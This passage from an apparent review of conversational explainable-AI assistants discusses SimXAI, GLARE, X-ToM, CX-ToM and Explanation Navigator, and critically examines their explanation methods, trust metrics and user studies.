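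The test favoured SimXAI's strengths to some extent, because some questions were designed to require several turns and were worded with "it". Many questions were also about facts, such as the highest value of a feature in the data, so a high score shows that people got information from the assistant, not necessarily that they understood the classifier. SimXAI's language model is also newer and larger than the translators used with TalkToModel, which had between 60 million and 6 billion parameters, so some of the improvement may come from the stronger language model rather than the assistant's design.

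### From question to call to answer

A user who has seen the heatmap of the Siamese cat, in which 28% of the weight lay on the background, might ask, "Would it still say Siamese cat if the background were hidden?" Here "it" refers to the classifier, not the heatmap or the explanation method, so answering the question requires running the classifier again.

SimXAI's "what if" function would not be enough. It takes a single input, the example to classify. A language model can write a changed patient record into that slot, but not a photograph with its background hidden. The assistant therefore needs several tools in a row. The names and numbers in this illustration are invented:

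| Call | Output |
|---|---|
| `find_region(photo, "cat")` | A mask that covers 50% of the picture |
| `hide(photo, outside=mask, fill="blur")` | An edited photograph |
| `classify(edited_photo)` | "Siamese cat" 0.84, "Egyptian cat" 0.09 |

A good answer would be: "Yes. With everything except the cat blurred, the label stays the same and its probability falls from 0.90 to 0.84." The assistant should also display the edited photograph, so the user can see whether the program that found the cat cut off its tail or counted the cushion as part of the animal. The sentence alone would not reveal these mistakes. Presenting a plan first, as ECHO does, would also help the user spot mistakes.

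The result is more informative than the heatmap's 28%. It shows that the cat is enough for the label in this photograph. But the classifier might still use the background, which might also be enough by itself. To test whether it is, the assistant would have to hide the cat and leave the background visible.

Suppose the user next asks, "And just the bottom right corner?" The assistant should use a blur again, but apply it to the original photograph. If it blurred the corner of the picture with the already blurred background, it would repeat TalkToModel's mistake of keeping a change that the user had dropped.

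An assistant for images therefore needs at least these tools:

- a segmentation model that turns words such as "face" or "background" into a mask
- an editor that can hide, blur or recolour a region
- access to the classifier, with the probabilities of all classes and not only the winner
- explanation methods that accept a class as input, so that it can compare "Siamese cat" with "Egyptian cat"
- a program that adds up attribution scores within a region
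- a search for counterfactual explanations that works on photographs
- records of the training data, the classifier's accuracy and the explanation method's settings

The language model can use most of these tools without taking the photograph as input, because it can refer to images by name and read text outputs. Vanbrabant and colleagues mention Visual ChatGPT, in which a text-only language model generates and edits images by calling vision programs. A text-only assistant would avoid the misreadings of coloured overlays, but it would depend entirely on the segmentation model to connect words with places in the photograph.

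### Hidden regions make unnatural pictures

A patient record with the glucose changed from 90 to 105 could still belong to a real patient, but a photograph with its background painted grey looks unnatural. That alone may lower the probability the classifier assigns to "Siamese cat", much as blacked-out patches distorted the tests on breast scans.

Replacing a cat with a flat grey patch can leave its outline visible, so a classifier may still recognise the ears and tail. Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli (2026), in *Local-to-Global Logical Explanations for Deep Vision Models*, therefore blur the hidden parts and soften the edge between hidden and visible areas. They acknowledge that blurred pictures can still be unnatural and plan to use programs that fill the gap with realistic content. Filling in a hidden background this way would make the picture look normal, but the assistant would then learn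 how the classifier responds to the cat against a different background rather than with no background at all.

No way of hiding a region is neutral, so an assistant should try several. In the illustration, the probability might be 0.84 with a blur, 0.71 with flat grey and 0.87 with a realistic new background. The assistant can say with some confidence that the label stays the same each time, but it cannot give a single figure for the effect of the background. If the label had changed only with grey, the assistant should say that the result depends on how the background is hidden.

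### GLARE: questions about many images

Someone who learns that a classifier labeled one photograph because of the cat's face may want to know whether it always relies on faces. Editing a single photograph can't answer that. In *GLARE*, Vasu and Mangannavar (2026) built an assistant that answers such questions by searching a database of explanations for many images.

The explanations come from Vasu and colleagues, who look for the smallest sets of objects that are enough to keep the classifier's score high. Let f(x) be the classifier's score for a class when it sees the whole image x, and f(x_S) its score when only the objects in the set S are visible and everything else is blurred. The set is sufficient if

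$$f(x_S)\ge 0.95\,f(x)$$

and minimal if no smaller set within it is also sufficient. Suppose a photograph of a bedroom contains only a bed, a wall and a lamp, and the whole image scores 10 for "bedroom", so a sufficient set must score at least 9.5:

| Visible objects | Score | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| Bed | 8.9 | No |
| Wall | 6.0 | No |
| Lamp | 2.0 | No |
| Bed and wall | 9.7 | Yes |
| Bed and lamp | 9.6 | Yes |
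| Wall and lamp | 7.1 | No |

This photograph has two minimal sufficient explanations, "bed and wall" and "bed and lamp". All three objects together are also sufficient, but not minimal. A real scene has too many objects to try every combination, so the search starts with everything blurred, reveals one object at a time and keeps only the three most promising sets at each stage.

The method joins explanations with "and" and "or" into a rule for the whole class. It first picks the explanation that accounts for the most images in the class, then the one that accounts for the most of the remaining images, and so on. For one classifier's "bedroom" class, the rule began with "bed" (26% of images), "wall and bed" (25%), "wall and background" (7%), "wall and sofa" (5%) and "wall" alone (4%). In ordinary logic, "wall and bed" would be redundant next to "bed", but it is listed separately because in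 those images the bed was not enough without the wall. For the two classes that Vasu and colleagues plot, 20 explanations covered about 85% of the held-out images.

Whether a set of objects counts as "sufficient" depends only on the score for one class. The test doesn't check whether another class scores higher, so the label could still change. The search also assumes that revealing more objects never lowers the score.

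### Fidelity of the stored explanations

Two figures describe how well the stored explanations match the classifier:

$$\text{Fidelity}^+=\frac{\text{score with all explanation objects removed}}{\text{original score}},\qquad \text{Fidelity}^-=\frac{\text{score with one explanation kept}}{\text{original score}}$$

A good explanation has a low Fidelity⁺, because the score drops sharply without its objects, and a Fidelity⁻ near 1, because those objects are enough by themselves. For the VGG-19 network behind GLARE's database, Vasu and colleagues report that removing the objects left an average of 11% of the score (Fidelity⁺ of 0.113), while keeping a single explanation left 99% (Fidelity⁻ of 0.992). The high Fidelity⁻ is unsurprising, since the search accepts only sets of objects that keep at least 95% of the score on the given image. Fidelity⁺ varies widely between images, with a standard deviation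 of 0.297.

The explanations fitted a vision transformer less well. Removing all the objects left the transformer with 31% of its score, so it must also have used something outside the explanations. Its average Fidelity⁻ was 1.029, which means some images scored higher with most of their objects blurred. That contradicts the assumption that revealing more never lowers the score. When Vasu and colleagues combined the explanations for all classes into one ordered list of rules, the list reproduced the VGG-19 network's decisions on 73.5% of the test images. All these figures depend on blurring, so the problems with blurring affect them too, and none of them measures whether GLARE answers questions correctly.

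### From a question to a database query

GLARE's language model translates a question into SQL. It chooses among 24 query templates, which range from simple percentages to comparisons between classes, and fills in the names of classes and objects. For "What percentage of bedroom images contain both bed and wall?", a simplified query might be:

```sql
SELECT 100.0 * SUM(bed = 1 AND wall = 1) / COUNT(*)
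FROM explanations
WHERE class = 'bedroom';
```

A program checks the query and runs it on the database. A second language model then puts the result into words. The user also sees a few of the images the result is based on, with the relevant objects marked.

Vasu and Mangannavar trained the translator on 50,000 artificial pairs of questions and queries. During training, a language model normally receives a penalty, or loss, for every token it predicts badly. GLARE counts the loss only for tokens in the SQL:

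$$L=-\sum_t m_t\,\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t})$$

Here p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token y at position t, and m is 1 inside the query and 0 everywhere else. The model is therefore not trained to reproduce the wording of questions. Vasu and Mangannavar argue that this teaches the structure of queries and discourages memorising the names of objects, but the names also occur in the SQL. They compare trained models with untrained ones and report no comparison with an ordinary loss, so the contribution of the restricted loss is unknown.

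An answer can be misleading even when the translation is correct. In one example, a user asks which objects appear with sculptures in living rooms, and GLARE replies that sculptures "most often appear with walls (80% of the time)". The database records which objects were important in the explanations, so the figure presumably describes what the classifier relied on rather than what the photographs contain. A count of the photographs' contents would probably be higher, since almost every living room has a wall. The reply also leaves out that the 80% is 12 of only 15 images.

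### How often GLARE finds the right answer

Vasu and Mangannavar compared GLARE with a program that matches questions to hand-written patterns. They counted an answer as right if the query returned the same result as the correct query. These are the scores for the main version, built on the language model Gemma 2 9B:

| Test questions | GLARE | Pattern matching |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from the training templates | 95.2% | 74.4% |
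| With misspellings | 79.6% | 48.7% |
| With garbled grammar | 67.9% | 84.3% |
| With words missing | 42.6% | 39.9% |

Without the special training, the same language model got 0.2% of the first set right. The trained model scored 89.6% without retraining on a second collection of images, Pascal VOC, which has different scenes and objects. Two other sizes of the same model scored 90.0% and 90.6%. Anyone adopting GLARE for a new classifier would therefore need a new database of explanations and a list of names, but probably no new training for the translator.

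GLARE did better with misspelled words, which a fixed pattern can't match, but garbled grammar hardly affects a program that looks only for keywords. Vasu and Mangannavar discount the grammar comparison because pattern matching ignores grammar altogether. Users who type carelessly still benefit from this robustness, whatever its source.

The main test overstates GLARE's accuracy, since its questions came from the same templates as the training questions. On 182 questions that asked for familiar things in unfamiliar ways, accuracy fell to 45.1%. It was 12% for informal questions, such as ones beginning "yo how many", and zero for comparisons and double negatives. GLARE correctly answered 19.5% of another 118 questions that needed kinds of SQL missing from its training. Its low accuracy on informal questions is a serious weakness, because some participants in the expert conversations wrote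 just as informally.

Wrong translations seldom produced an error message. Across these 300 harder questions, 99.3% of the queries ran but only 35.0% returned the right result, so nearly two thirds of the questions led to a valid answer to some other question. Vasu and Mangannavar call this graceful degradation, since GLARE falls back on the closest available template. For a user it is worse than a refusal, because nothing shows that the question was replaced. It would be safer to offer a list of possible questions when the interpretation is uncertain, as XAgent does, or to restate the query in plain language above each answer.

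The conclusion of *GLARE* describes the exchange as a dialogue, but the tests use single questions, so they do not show whether the system could handle "And in kitchens?" after a question about bedrooms. Vasu and Mangannavar conclude that plain-language querying "substantially improves the accessibility and usability" of explanations, but their experiments measure only how accurately GLARE translates questions. They did not test it on any users, so the paper does not show whether people would ask it useful questions or understand a classifier better after reading its answers.

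## Choosing explanations from an estimate of the user's beliefs

SimXAI and GLARE answer the questions users ask. But people who have misunderstood a classifier may not know what to ask, and a classifier with a thousand categories allows 999 "why not" questions about every photograph. Two early dialogue systems therefore estimated what the user believed and chose the next explanation accordingly. *X-ToM* (Akula, Liu and colleagues, 2019) did this for models that recognise people's body parts, poses and actions. *CX-ToM* (Akula, Wang and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to general image classifiers and replaced the heatmap with a counterfactual explanation. "ToM" stands for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others perceive and believe.

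### X-ToM: a game with a blurred photograph

In X-ToM, the user sees a blurred photograph and has to work out, for example, whether the person in it is running or walking. The program has the sharp photograph and has already located the body parts. The user picks a question from a list, such as "Where is the left arm?", and the program answers by unblurring a round patch called a bubble. Akula and colleagues mention that a language component could map free-form questions to those on the list.

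After each question, the program updates its estimate of what the user has understood:

$$p(u\mid h,q,T)\;\propto\;p(q\mid h,u,T)\;p(h\mid u,T)\;p(u,T)$$

Here u is a possible state of the user's understanding, q the question, h the bubbles so far and T the task. All states start out equally probable. Suppose there are only two states, one in which the user has recognised the left arm and one in which they haven't, and that no bubbles have appeared yet. If users who have recognised the arm have a 10% chance of asking where it is, and the others a 40% chance, the question raises the probability that this user hasn't recognised it from 50% to 80%.

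A neural network then chooses the next bubble's size and sharpness, the body part, and whether the evidence shown is the part itself, the smaller parts that make it up, or its surroundings. Akula and colleagues trained this network on games with about 2,400 online workers, rewarding it when players solved the task, felt confident and were satisfied with the bubbles.

They also trained a version that did not estimate the user's understanding, and tested each version in 500 games. With the estimate, players solved 81.3% of the tasks and needed 10.5 bubbles on average. Without it, they solved 77.1% and needed 28. The estimate therefore mainly shortened the dialogue. With bubbles that three graduate students had selected by hand, the success rate was 78.9% with only 6 bubbles. All these figures measure how well players recognised a blurred picture, not how well they understood the program.

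### Fault-lines

The explanations in CX-ToM, called fault-lines, come from an earlier paper, *CoCoX* (Akula, Wang and Zhu, 2020), which had no dialogue. A fault-line is the smallest set of visual features that must be added to or removed from an image to make the classifier switch from its predicted class to another specified class. In cognitive psychology, the term refers to the features people focus on when they imagine an alternative.

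For a photograph that the classifier has labelled "goat", the fault-line for "sheep" is to add wool and remove the beard and horns. These differences explain why the classifier chose "goat" over "sheep". A Grad-CAM map for "goat" might highlight the head, but it couldn't show that the missing wool mattered.

Akula and colleagues find the candidate features in three steps:

1. They run Grad-CAM on the training images and keep the patches that most influence each class.
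2. They group the patches that the network represents in similar ways. Each group, such as patches of woolly fur, becomes one feature.
3. They measure how strongly each feature affects each class. To do this, they find the direction in the network's activations that separates examples of the feature from random examples, and calculate how fast the class score rises in that direction.

A search then looks for the best combination of changes:

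$$\min_{\delta_{pred},\,\delta_{alt}}\;\alpha\,\max\{g_{pred}(I')-g_{alt}(I'),\,-\tau\}+\beta\lVert\delta_{pred}\rVert_1+\lambda\lVert\delta_{alt}\rVert_1$$

The entries of δ_pred are −1 for each goat feature to remove and 0 for each one to keep. Those of δ_alt are 1 for each sheep feature to add and 0 otherwise. I′ is the altered image, and g gives its score for each class. The first term falls as the "sheep" score rises relative to the "goat" score, but stops falling once "sheep" leads by τ. The other two terms penalize every change.

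Suppose "goat" leads "sheep" by 5 points. Adding wool reduces the lead by 3, removing the horns by 2, removing the beard by 1.5 and removing the upright tail by 0.5. With τ = 1, α = 1 and a charge of 0.5 per change, the search compares totals such as these:

| Changes | Goat's lead | First term | Charge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Add wool | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Add wool, remove horns | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
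| Add wool, remove horns and beard | −1.5 | −1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Add wool, remove horns, beard and tail | −2 | −1 | 2 | 1 |

The fourth row has the lowest total, so it is the fault-line. With a penalty of 2 per change, the search would stop before "sheep" became the highest-scoring class, so the result is a true fault-line only if the penalties are low enough.

The published formula for I′ multiplies the network's activations by both sets of changes, so if either set is empty, all the activations become zero. Taken literally, the formula could not produce a fault-line that only adds something, such as the paper's example of adding stripes to turn "dog" into "thylacine", so the software presumably computes something else.

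The search also changes only activations in the last convolutional layer, not the photograph. There is therefore no picture of the goat with wool added, and nobody checks that the classifier would call such a picture a sheep. An assistant that hides a region and reruns the classifier can show the user the edited picture. Akula and colleagues criticise heatmaps, but their own method for finding features starts with Grad-CAM, a heatmap technique. Their method produces groups of patches without names, and the published algorithm has no step that attaches a word such as "wool".

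### One turn of the dialogue

In an example from Akula and colleagues, the classifier labels a photograph "woman", and the other possible classes are "man" and "deer". A turn goes as follows:

1. The user asks why the classifier chose "woman".
2. CX-ToM estimates what the user believes about the classifier. One user may trust it to recognise a person but doubt that it can tell women from men. Another may doubt that it can recognise people at all.
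3. CX-ToM picks the pair of classes that addresses the doubt, which is woman and man for the first user and woman and deer for the second.
4. It shows the fault-line for that pair. For "deer", this might include adding antlers.

Both users would see the same heatmap for "woman". *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) argues that every explanation method contains at least an implicit model of the learner. With a fixed heatmap, the implicit assumption is that everyone needs to learn the same thing.

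The actual system is cruder than this example. The user picks a photograph, then chooses the alternative class from a drop-down menu of suggestions made by a trained network. After seeing the fault-line, the user answers a question about which features mattered. During training, the network received a higher reward for correct answers and short dialogues. But its only information about the dialogue is which classes have already come up, so it has no explicit record of whether the user doubts that the classifier can recognise people. In effect, it learned which comparisons tend to help people in general from interactions with only 15 users. Akula and colleagues say that they are not trying to model a human mind in any depth, and they describe the task as a simple learning problem.

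### Justified trust

Both papers measure whether users' trust in the classifier is justified. **Justified positive trust** is the percentage of correctly classified images for which the user expects the classifier to be right. **Justified negative trust** is the percentage of misclassified images for which the user expects it to be wrong.

Suppose a classifier gets six of ten images right and four wrong. A careful user expects it to succeed on five of the six and to fail on three of the four. The table compares this user with one who trusts the classifier blindly and one who never trusts it:

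| User | Justified positive trust | Justified negative trust | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 5/6 = 83% | 3/4 = 75% | 158% |
| Always trusting | 6/6 = 100% | 0/4 = 0% | 100% |
| Never trusting | 0/6 = 0% | 4/4 = 100% | 100% |

The user who always trusts the classifier would score highest on a rating scale for trust but couldn't identify any errors. The sum penalises blind trust because the negative half falls each time a user wrongly expects success. Random guessing doesn't raise the sum either. Someone who expects success on a random 70% of images will average 70% on the positive half and 30% on the negative half, which again adds up to 100%.

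Real users start out close to a user who always trusts the classifier. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, asked people which of two labels a classifier had given to a photograph. Without any explanation, participants predicted 85% of its correct decisions but only 33% of its errors, because they expected it to see what they saw. With heatmaps and helpful example images, they predicted slightly fewer of the correct decisions (79%) but more of the errors (44%). Users can therefore have high justified positive trust because they assume that the classifier sees like a person, without knowing anything about how it works.

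### The human studies

Akula and colleagues tested X-ToM on 120 people from a university's psychology subject pool. One group saw only the program's answers, another saw the answers with heatmaps, and the third used X-ToM. All then saw new, sharp photographs and predicted which body parts the program would detect. The X-ToM group scored significantly higher on both kinds of justified trust (p < 0.01), while the heatmap group did no better than the group that saw only answers. However, the test favoured X-ToM because it included questions on how the program infers one body part from others, which the bubbles had shown but heatmaps don't.

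The CX-ToM study used VGG-16, a convolutional network from 2014, with 80 categories of photographs. Akula and colleagues assigned 12 laypeople to each group and, in a separate comparison, 5 people with experience training image classifiers. Participants studied 25 photographs with the classifier's labels and, except in the control group, one type of explanation. They then predicted the label for 8 new photographs without explanations.

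| Explanation | Justified trust, laypeople | Justified trust, specialists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | 28.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 29.2% | 39.1% |
| SHAP | 40.9% | not tested |
| LIME | 46.1% | 42.1% |
| TCAV (importance of concepts such as stripes) | 49.7% | 55.1% |
| CVE (counterfactual that swaps image regions) | 50.9% | 64.5% |
| CEM (features whose presence or absence matters) | 51.0% | 61.1% |
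| Fault-lines, without the user model | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| Fault-lines, with the user model | 72.1% | 74.5% |

It is unclear what these percentages measure. The paper defines justified trust as the sum of the two percentages described above, so guessing should give about 100%, but it lists random guessing at 6.6%, about what guessing among 15 labels would give. If the score is the share of the eight labels that a participant predicted correctly, every participant's score is a multiple of 12.5%. The standard deviation among the 12 laypeople who used CX-ToM would then have to be around 5 points or more, but the paper gives 1.1. The ranking may still be right, but there is little reason to trust the exact gaps.

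### Dialogue, user model or counterfactual?

Akula and colleagues credit CX-ToM's success to explanations that are iterative, conceptual and counterfactual. Taken at face value, their numbers suggest that the type of explanation mattered far more than the user model. Laypeople who saw fault-lines without the user model scored 39.9 points higher than those who saw Grad-CAM maps, and the user model added another 3.0. For specialists, the differences were 31.4 and 4.0 points. Switching from Grad-CAM maps to fault-lines therefore accounts for about nine tenths of the total gain.

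The user model's contribution was small but consistent. Akula and colleagues repeated the comparison on two other networks, ResNet-50 and PACNet, and the version with the user model scored 1.0 to 4.1 points higher each time. But these groups had only two or four people each, and the paper reports no significance test for this difference. In X-ToM, estimating the user's understanding had a clearer benefit, but it mostly reduced the number of bubbles used.

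Neither study varied dialogue separately, so its effect is unknown. No group discussed heatmaps in a dialogue, and none saw the fault-lines that CX-ToM selected as a fixed series of pictures. Participants also could not ask questions in their own words, so the results provide little evidence about free-form conversation.

Neither counterfactuals nor concepts alone explain the fault-lines' large advantage. Compared with fault-lines, laypeople scored 18.2 points lower with CVE, which is also counterfactual, and 19.4 points lower with TCAV, which also uses concepts. Perhaps people need both, since "add wool" is easier to apply to a new photograph than a swapped image region. However, Akula and colleagues removed noisy features and fault-lines by hand, and they report no similar clean-up for the other methods. Without this clean-up, the advantage might be smaller.

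Akula and colleagues' claim that heatmaps are not enough is too broad. They report that Grad-CAM and two similar methods did not differ significantly from no explanation. But LIME and SHAP also produce attribution pictures, and laypeople who saw those scored about twice as high as the control group. In another test, with four people per group, those shown Grad-CAM maps correctly judged ResNet-50 more reliable than the older AlexNet, though their average confidence was only 2.6 out of 9, compared with 7.7 for CX-ToM. Akula and colleagues also cite a study that found attention unhelpful as an explanation, but that study examined text models. The evidence better supports the conclusion that participants learned little from Grad-CAM maps about which labels VGG-16 would choose, and much more from hand-checked fault-lines.

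Evidence from another field also suggests that counterfactuals can help. In a study summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, therapists and laypeople made decisions with AI advice. Counterfactual explanations reduced over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) by 21% compared with feature-importance scores. However, people given wrong advice did worse with either explanation than people working without AI. Participants also rated the importance scores as more useful and trustworthy, whereas those in the CX-ToM study preferred fault-lines.

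### What later work kept

Later papers also combine concepts with comparisons between classes in their explanations. *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) adds a constraint that CoCoX lacked, to ensure that the concepts it finds are valid, and can analyse many images at once. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) cites CoCoX and also uses automatically extracted concepts to explain decisions between two classes.

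Other researchers use a user model without a dialogue. In *I-CEE*, Rong, Qian and colleagues (2023) ask a user to label some images, then estimate from the labels how well the user applies each concept the classifier relies on. Their program then selects training images, with Grad-CAM maps, that should correct the user's mistakes. In a study with 100 people, they compared it with Yang and colleagues' method, which models a typical user instead of an individual.

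For road signs, participants with the individual model predicted the classifier's labels more accurately, by 11.5% (p = 0.007). For birds, there was no significant difference overall, though they did somewhat better on images the classifier got wrong (46.3% versus 40.3%). The study did not test whether the program can adapt to real differences between people, because Rong and colleagues had prepared the explanations for one simulated user and first had participants study two classes so that they would think like that user.

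*SNAPE-PM* (2025) describes a system that updates its model of the listener from their feedback and uses it to decide how to continue the explanation, but the system was evaluated with simulated listeners. User models have not become standard. In *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction*, Bauer, Gachot and colleagues (2025) find that research on explanation still focuses mainly on the AI system and often neglects the user.

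EMCEE and SimXAI use the earlier conversation as context but keep no separate estimate of the user's beliefs. However, their users can state beliefs in their own words, as did the people who thought that Grad-CAM measured temperature. X-ToM and CX-ToM never had this kind of evidence, and X-ToM had to infer what a user understood from a choice on a list.

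## Correcting conclusions the explanation does not support

A follow-up question can reveal that the user has misread the explanation. Someone who asks, "So it wouldn't recognise the cat without the face?" assumes that a heatmap shows what the classifier would do with a different picture. An assistant that only answers the question leaves that assumption in place. Xuan and colleagues built an assistant that corrects such assumptions before answering, though they tested it on credit records, not images.

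Correcting a user's conclusion requires knowing the explanation's scope, meaning the conclusions it can support. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier experiment in which 200 people were given four kinds of explanation for programs that predict disease risk. For each kind, participants judged whether statements were true, false or impossible to infer. When the explanation could settle a statement, 68% judged it correctly using a chart of feature importance, and 85% did so using a plot of how the prediction changes with two features. When it could not, the best result for any of the four kinds was 39%, and these two easily read charts did worse than that. People who over-read the importance chart were also more confident than those who recognised its limits. The programs were simple enough for the explanations to match them exactly, so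 the errors came from the readers and not from unfaithful explanations.

### Nine interviews

To find out how such errors arise, Xuan and colleagues interviewed nine people without training in machine learning, for 70 to 90 minutes each. The interviews concerned a neural network that scores applications for a higher credit limit. An applicant called Alex had scored 31 and needed 50. Participants studied three explanations of his score, one at a time:

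- **Feature importance**, calculated with SHAP, showed how far each of six features, such as his on-time payment rate, had raised or lowered his score.
- **A counterfactual explanation** showed the smallest set of changes that would have led to a different outcome.
- **Individual conditional expectation (ICE)** showed a curve for each feature, tracing how Alex's score would change if that feature changed and the others stayed the same.

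Participants used each explanation to answer the same four questions, but no explanation contained enough information to answer all four. The table shows how many of the nine participants gave an answer that the explanation did not support.

| Question | Feature importance | Counterfactual | ICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which three features affected the score most? | Answerable | 7 | 9 |
| Did the current value of a feature help or hurt? | Answerable | 4 | 6 |
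| Would a higher value raise or lower the score? | 4 | 1 | Answerable |
| What could Alex change to reach 50? | 3 | Answerable | Answerable |

Participants generally read the answerable parts correctly. Xuan and colleagues write that participants rarely concluded that information was missing, but the table lists unsupported answers in only 34 of 63 possible cases, a little over half.

All nine treated the shape or steepness of an ICE curve as a sign of the feature's importance. But a steep curve shows how much the score could change, not how much Alex's current value contributed to it. Four made the opposite mistake with feature importance. They saw that a feature had lowered the score and inferred from this which way to change it. The inferred direction may be right, but the attribution does not establish it. In the sickness example used earlier to introduce SHAP, fever had an attribution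 of +1, yet removing the fever would have raised the score from 2 to 5.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem is general. Their theorem covers methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, that are complete (the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline) and linear (features that don't interact get the scores they would get alone). For reasonably flexible models, no way of reading such attributions is guaranteed to beat random guessing about whether the output rises or falls when a feature increases. One cause is that the attribution also depends on how the model behaves near the baseline, which may be far from the actual input. For example, in the one-input network whose output stays flat above 1, an input of 2 gets full credit, although moving it to 1.5 or 2.5 would not change the output. Bilodeau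 and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly on changed inputs instead.

Xuan and colleagues call explanations like these "leaky". The explanations omit details of how they work to keep things simple, but a reader needs those details to judge which conclusions are valid. Participants filled the gaps with plausible assumptions.

Even specialists can misjudge which conclusions an explanation supports. Participants used ICE curves to answer the last question by adding up the effects of several changes, and Xuan and colleagues count this as supported. But each curve keeps the other features fixed, so adding the effects works only if the features don't interact. In their later experiment, they asked participants for a single change.

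### More explanations, same misreading

Showing participants all three explanations together did not solve the problem, so missing information was not its only cause. They saw the explanations side by side on a dashboard and answered the questions again, but tended to pick a favourite and use it for everything. One had ranked the features by their ICE curves, then looked at the feature-importance chart and took the apparent agreement as proof that ICE could rank features. Another found the importance chart confusing and ignored it.

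In the last part of the interview, participants chose one explanation and discussed it with an assistant that used tool calling to answer each question with a suitable explanation. This made the right information easier to find, but participants often kept their misreadings. One participant read about feature importance and still believed that the features in the counterfactual explanation must be the important ones. Another wanted to keep using ICE to rank features because it also showed the effect of changes. The assistant had answered their questions without saying why the first explanation couldn't answer them.

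These participants may well have learned correct facts about Alex's score, but they still held a false belief about a type of explanation, which could mislead them the next time they saw one without an assistant. However, the evidence comes from nine people who had already spent a long time forming opinions about the three explanations, and Xuan and colleagues do not report how many kept their misreadings after the conversation.

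### Explanation Navigator

Research on learning suggests a remedy. People revise a misconception more readily if a text states it, says why it is wrong and supplies the correct alternative, than if the text gives only the correct information. Explanation Navigator, the improved assistant, applies this to follow-up questions. If a user is looking at an ICE curve and asks which feature mattered most, it works through four steps:

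1. **Identify what the user wants to know.** Here it is a ranking of the features by importance.
2. **Check this against the scope of the current explanation.** ICE cannot rank features.
3. **Say why the inference fails.** The program tested one feature at a time and kept the rest fixed, so the curves show the effect of changes and not how much each feature contributed to the current score.
4. **Offer an explanation that answers the question.** The assistant shows the feature-importance chart and says why it is suitable.

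When the current explanation is enough to answer the question, the assistant skips the last two steps and answers directly. The original explanation stays on the screen throughout, so the user can compare the two.

The developers store an entry for each method so that the assistant does not rely on the language model for the method's scope. Each entry describes the method's purpose, its mechanism (how the program produces the explanation) and its boundaries (which conclusions the explanation cannot support). For example, the entry for feature importance states that the chart compares the applicant with an average applicant, so it accounts only for this applicant's current score and does not predict the effect of changes. The boundaries also list misreadings that came up in the interviews.

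GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model, handles the first two steps, calls tools to get the charts and numbers, and writes the reply. In a check of 100 questions from the later experiment, it chose a suitable tool for 83. That check did not measure how often the assistant judged the scope correctly or gave an unnecessary warning.

### Testing 316 people without the assistant

Xuan and colleagues then ran an online experiment with 316 people, most of whom reported little knowledge of AI. Each participant was in one of three groups and saw either feature importance or ICE. The first group had only the explanation and a short note about what it shows. The second also talked to an assistant that performed the first three steps, so it warned them about unsupported conclusions but offered no other explanation. The third talked to the full Navigator.

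Participants practised on two sample applicants, and those with an assistant had to ask at least five questions about each. Everyone then took a ten-question test, without the assistant, on two new applicants. Each question had a "cannot tell from this explanation" option, which was the correct answer to six of the ten.

| Correct answers | Explanation only | Scope warnings | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
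| **Feature importance: overall** | 49.3% | 61.5% | 76.0% |
| Within scope | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| Outside scope | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| **ICE: overall** | 40.1% | 49.2% | 72.0% |
| Within scope (calculated from the other two rows) | about 76% | about 72% | about 89% |
| Outside scope | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

The largest gains were on questions outside the explanation's scope. Without an assistant, people given feature importance did about as well on these questions as random guessing (28%), and people given ICE did worse. The warnings helped, and the full Navigator helped significantly more with both types of explanation, but its users still drew an unsupported conclusion on more than a third of these questions.

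Users of the full Navigator learned to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Their overall scores alone don't show this, because an assistant could raise those scores just by making people more cautious. Someone who ticked "cannot tell" every time would get 60%, more than either group without an assistant. But such caution would lower scores on answerable questions, and Navigator users improved on those too, by 12.8 points for feature importance and 13.4 for ICE.

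Some of the published figures are inconsistent. With four questions inside the scope and six outside, the separate scores for feature importance give overall scores of 44.3% without an assistant and 71.6% with the Navigator, not the published 49.3% and 76.0%, though the gain is about 27 points either way. For ICE, the calculated scores suggest that warnings alone made people slightly worse at answerable questions, which would be a sign of excessive caution. However, Xuan and colleagues report no significant difference between the two assistants on these questions. That is hard to reconcile with a gap of about 17 points, because they found the smaller gain of 13.4 points significant.

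Participants' ratings barely reflected what they had learned. They did not find the explanations significantly easier to understand with either assistant. Those who received only warnings about feature importance rated the chart as less detailed than the group without an assistant did, probably because they had just learned what was missing from it. Those who used the full Navigator rated the chart as more detailed than the warnings-only group did. For ICE, perceived detail did not differ significantly. For both types of explanation, participants found the full Navigator more useful than the warnings-only version.

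Xuan and colleagues did not test an assistant that supplied the right explanation without scope warnings, because the interviews had suggested that this didn't work. The experiment therefore shows that a second explanation helps people who also receive warnings, but it doesn't show whether the warnings add to that benefit. Many participants might have understood how feature importance and ICE differ just from seeing them side by side.

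The groups with an assistant also had other advantages over the group without one. They spent about 16 minutes on the study instead of 10, and before the conversation they read a page that told them to find out what the explanation could and could not show. The page suggested asking whether the explanation applied only to this applicant and whether a better payment rate would raise the score, and the test contained very similar questions. Reading the page may account for part of the gain from warnings, but not for the difference between the two assistants, since both groups read it. It may also partly explain why 77.5% of participants' questions were outside the scope of the explanation they were shown.

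The test covered the same kinds of misreading that the boundaries were written to correct. High scores therefore show that people remembered limits the assistant had explained minutes before. It is unknown whether they would recognise a limit that nobody had mentioned, or still remember the explained ones a week later.

### An illustrative scope entry for Grad-CAM

An assistant for images would need similar entries for heatmaps. The following entry for Grad-CAM is an illustration and does not come from Xuan and colleagues' system.

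**Purpose.** The map shows roughly where in this photograph the classifier found evidence for one class, such as "Siamese cat".

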